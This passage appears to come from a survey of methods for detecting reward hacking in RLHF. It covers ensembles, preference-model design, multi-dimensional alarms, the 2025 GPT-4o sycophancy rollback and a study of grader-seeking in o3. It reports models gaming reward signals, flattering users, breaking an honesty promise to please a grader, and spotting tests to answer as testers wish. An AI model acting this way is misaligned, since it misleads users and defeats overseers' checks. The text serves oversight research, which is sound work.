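Measuring quality separately during training can reveal reward hacking. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping RLHF runs early. When a rule based on a separate evaluation stopped a run for reward hacking, it was right 98.3% of the time, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss leveled off caught 38.3% of the hacking runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at about the same point in both.

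Separate evaluations cost money and work only if they don't share the reward model's mistakes, so some researchers have looked for signals inside the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy's internal activations differed clearly between eight responses that exploited this and eight normal ones. This is promising, but the researchers already knew which responses were exploits. An overseer would need the signal to detect exploits that nobody had identified yet.

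Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, trained a detector of this kind for robots. Their reward model takes a computer-generated video of what a robot's actions would lead to and predicts an overall score and five separate qualities, including safety and progress on the task. It rated a new sequence of actions above the existing one in 310 test cases, and in 219 of them the new sequence did worse when the robot carried it out in simulation.

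The team then trained a second model, the auditor, on cases with known outcomes. It takes the overall score, the five predictions and measures of their uncertainty, and estimates the risk that the score is much too high. Of the 310 cases, 23 were serious overestimates. The auditor's AUROC was 0.77. The fifth of cases it rated riskiest contained 14 of the 23, and the safest fifth contained one. When the reward model predicted only the overall score, the system produced robots that succeeded at slightly fewer tasks (74.6% compared with 76.3%).

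Separate scores helped a little, but the auditor depended on real outcomes as training labels. A simulator can easily record a robot's collision, but for a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a new human judgment of the answers the reward model scored highest.

### The case against unrestricted pairwise models

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives the main argument that policies would find reward models harder to exploit than pairwise preference models. If people's preferences follow a score, a reward model can pool evidence from many comparisons, whereas an unrestricted pairwise model has to learn each pair separately. However, a pairwise model can represent preference cycles that scores distort, which might make it harder to exploit.

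Their example has K responses to one prompt and n labels for every pair. To keep the mathematics simple, it replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with a straight line:

P(i ≻ j) = ½ + r(i) − r(j).

The pairwise estimate for responses i and j is the share of their n labels that favour i. The reward estimate for i is the sum of (this share − ½) over every other response j, divided by K. Every comparison involving i therefore improves its reward estimate.

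Both methods come with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error on any pair is at most

√( ln(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n) )

for the pairwise estimates and

√( 2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / (nK²) )

for those based on scores. The largest error matters because a policy searches for whatever the evaluator overrates most. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the pairwise bound is larger by a factor of √K, which is 4 for 16 responses. The constants make a difference at this size. With 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the bounds are 0.21 and 0.09, a ratio of 2.4.

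These are upper bounds in a toy setting, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove that the actual errors are larger. But in this example we can also calculate typical errors. If all the true probabilities are close to ½, the standard error of a pairwise estimate with K responses is √(K/2) times that of a score-based one, or about 2.8 times for 16 responses. Pooling therefore does reduce error, as long as a true score exists.

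If no single set of scores fits the preferences, a scalar model has an error that more labels never remove. In the three-annotator cycle, it predicts 50% where the truth is 67%. A pairwise estimate starts out noisier but approaches the truth as labels accumulate, so the better choice depends on how many labels each pair has. With 16 responses and a cyclic component that shifts a pair's probability by 17 percentage points, as in that cycle, the pairwise estimate has the smaller average squared error once there are about seven labels per pair. If the shift is only 5 points, this takes about 88 labels per pair.

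When each pair has only one label, as in many preference datasets, a scalar model may well be closer to the truth even if the cycles are real. The example exaggerates the difference for trained neural networks, though, because they learn from similar responses and other prompts. The General Preference Model also shares information between pairs, since it uses the same embedding for a response in all its comparisons.

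### Searching for comparisons that models get wrong

Overseers can also get warnings from an ensemble, a group of models trained separately to predict the same preferences. Early work, from 2023 and 2024, mostly used ensembles to lower the reward for responses on which the models disagreed. In one of these papers, Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Duan and colleagues add that training and running several large models is expensive.

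Formenti and colleagues use an ensemble to find errors that people could correct. They trained five preference models with the General Preference Model's design, each on different prompts from UltraFeedback. Another language model supplied the labels, so an "error" means a disagreement with that model rather than with a person.

Disagreement among the five models was a moderately useful guide to their errors, with an AUROC of 0.67 for detecting them. On new comparisons, the models' average was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of cases where they agreed most, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most.

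Then they trained two language models, a Leader and a Follower. The Leader answers a prompt, and the Follower reads the answer and writes an alternative, trying to make the five preference models disagree as much as possible about the pair. The Leader learns to write answers that make this difficult. A penalty keeps both language models close to their starting versions. When asked who founded the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A, the Leader gave the name in the passage, S. Truett Cathy, and the Follower added a guess, unsupported by the passage, that the S stood for Stephen.

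The table compares the pair of models before and after training. A comparison counts as flagged if the ensemble disagreed on it more than on 90% of the untrained pair's comparisons. It counts as a reversal if the ensemble's average favoured one response and most of the labelling model's verdicts favoured the other.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Flagged reversals | 9.6% | 4.4% |
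| Flagged reversals where over 80% of verdicts went the other way | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| All reversals, flagged or not | 19.4% | 34.3% |

Training more than doubled the yield of flagged reversals. But the untrained pair produced more reversals overall, and reversals made up about 44% of its flagged comparisons, compared with 30% for the trained pair. If human labels are scarce, an overseer might do better to generate many ordinary comparisons and have people label only the flagged ones. The trained pair is more useful if generating responses is the main constraint, or if it finds kinds of error that ordinary sampling misses, which the experiments don't test.

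Flags also missed about half of the trained pair's reversals and 87% of the untrained pair's, which fell below the threshold. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. If all five learned from labels that favoured long answers, they would all rank a padded answer above a concise one, and an overseer who looked only at disagreement would miss the error. An ensemble is better at exposing gaps in the data than faults in the labels. It is also unclear whether retraining on the reversals makes the preference models harder to exploit.

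### Watching several dimensions at once

Training on a single total score can also hide that a model is improving on one quality while getting worse on another. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) try to detect this from the preference model's own output. Their method, GPRL, uses a General Preference Model that places each response in three planes, which they treat as three dimensions of quality. The dimensions have no labels, but the researchers describe them as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

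For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses. In each of three dimensions, GPRL averages a response's scores against the other seven, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. Training uses the sum of the three advantages.

Suppose a response has an advantage of 1.5 in one dimension and −0.4 in each of two others. The total is +0.7, so training makes the response more likely, even though it improves one quality at the expense of two. Umer and colleagues prove that the total is higher for a balanced response than for a one-sided one when the one-sided response loses more in other dimensions than it gains in one, which follows from adding up the advantages.

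Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because without it the dimension with the most variable raw scores would dominate the total. When all three dimensions shared one common scale, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 56.5% to 52.3%, and its average answer length grew from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens. The same kind of training with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gave a win rate of 41.9%.

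GPRL also has an alarm. It tracks what share of the variation in raw scores belongs to each dimension and compares the current shares, α₁ to α₃, with those at the start of training:

imbalance = Σ αₗ ln(αₗ / αₗ at the start).

If the three dimensions start with equal shares of the variation, the imbalance reaches the alarm threshold of 0.2 when one dimension's share rises to about 64%. A controller then reduces that dimension's weight, raises the others and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows win rates after each pass through the prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter preference model.

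| Controller | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

The controller clearly prevented a decline, but the alarm might not have warned an overseer in time. With the controller off, the win rate dropped by 3 points during the third pass, yet the imbalance was only 0.11 at the end of that pass. With a smaller preference model, the win rate had also started to fall by the end of the third pass, when the imbalance was 0.18. With the larger model, the imbalance reached 0.27 by the end of the fifth pass, but by then the policy was worse than after the first. The imbalance may have briefly crossed the threshold in the middle of a pass, which would explain why the controller made a difference before the end of the fifth pass.

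Lowering the threshold isn't an easy fix, because the shares can also change for good reasons. Setting the threshold to 0.05 reduced the final win rate to 52.4%, about the same as with no controller.

The evidence that GPRL catches exploitation is therefore indirect. It consists of shorter answers and a language model's verdicts, and nobody checked whether individual responses were exploits. An error that raised all three dimensions together would leave the shares unchanged. An error in a quality that the preference model had never learned could also leave them unchanged, a limitation that Umer and colleagues acknowledge.

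### The GPT-4o release

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, so its experience in April 2025 tests whether several signals are enough. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

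OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same, just as shifting weight from safety to helpfulness reversed the ranking in the earlier two-response example. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

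Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tested the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

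Keeping the reward signals separate might have helped. A log that showed the primary reward falling while the thumbs reward rose would have suggested a tradeoff between them. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone had such a log, but it would only have added to the evidence against the release that the company already had from its testers. The test with users was also a poor check on the new reward because both measured whether people liked the answers, so flattery that raised one would probably raise the other.

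Preventing the release of a sycophantic model would have required a measure of sycophancy and a rule that a bad result could stop a release even when users were pleased. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches when testers judge that a model behaves badly, even if the metrics look good.

### Models that try to please the grader

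All these checks compare the policy's answers with some better measure of quality, so they can't show why a policy gives good answers. It may have learned to do what its developers want, or it may have learned to work out what the grader (whatever scores its answers) will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, these two kinds of policy act alike and get the same rewards, whether the grader returns one score, a probability for each pair, a distribution or a list of named qualities.

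*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tunes two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then give both copies the same task and compare their behavior.

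The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that the others shared it, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please the user. To check the final method, the team trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

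They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that had no safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 other sets of coding tasks, the documents concerned harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader also generally grew during training on these tasks, though the trend varied between sets.

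Training a model to exploit its tests made the effect stronger. The researchers tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to do this. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The tests used coding tasks, and the o3 versions lacked the safety training that a released model would get, so the results don't give a rate for deployed assistants. They do show that a policy's good behaviour can depend on what it thinks earns reward, which an overseer who reads only the rewards can't detect. Running the test requires permission to fine-tune the model, which outside auditors often lack. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants would be easier, but the researchers found that models sometimes recognized this as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.
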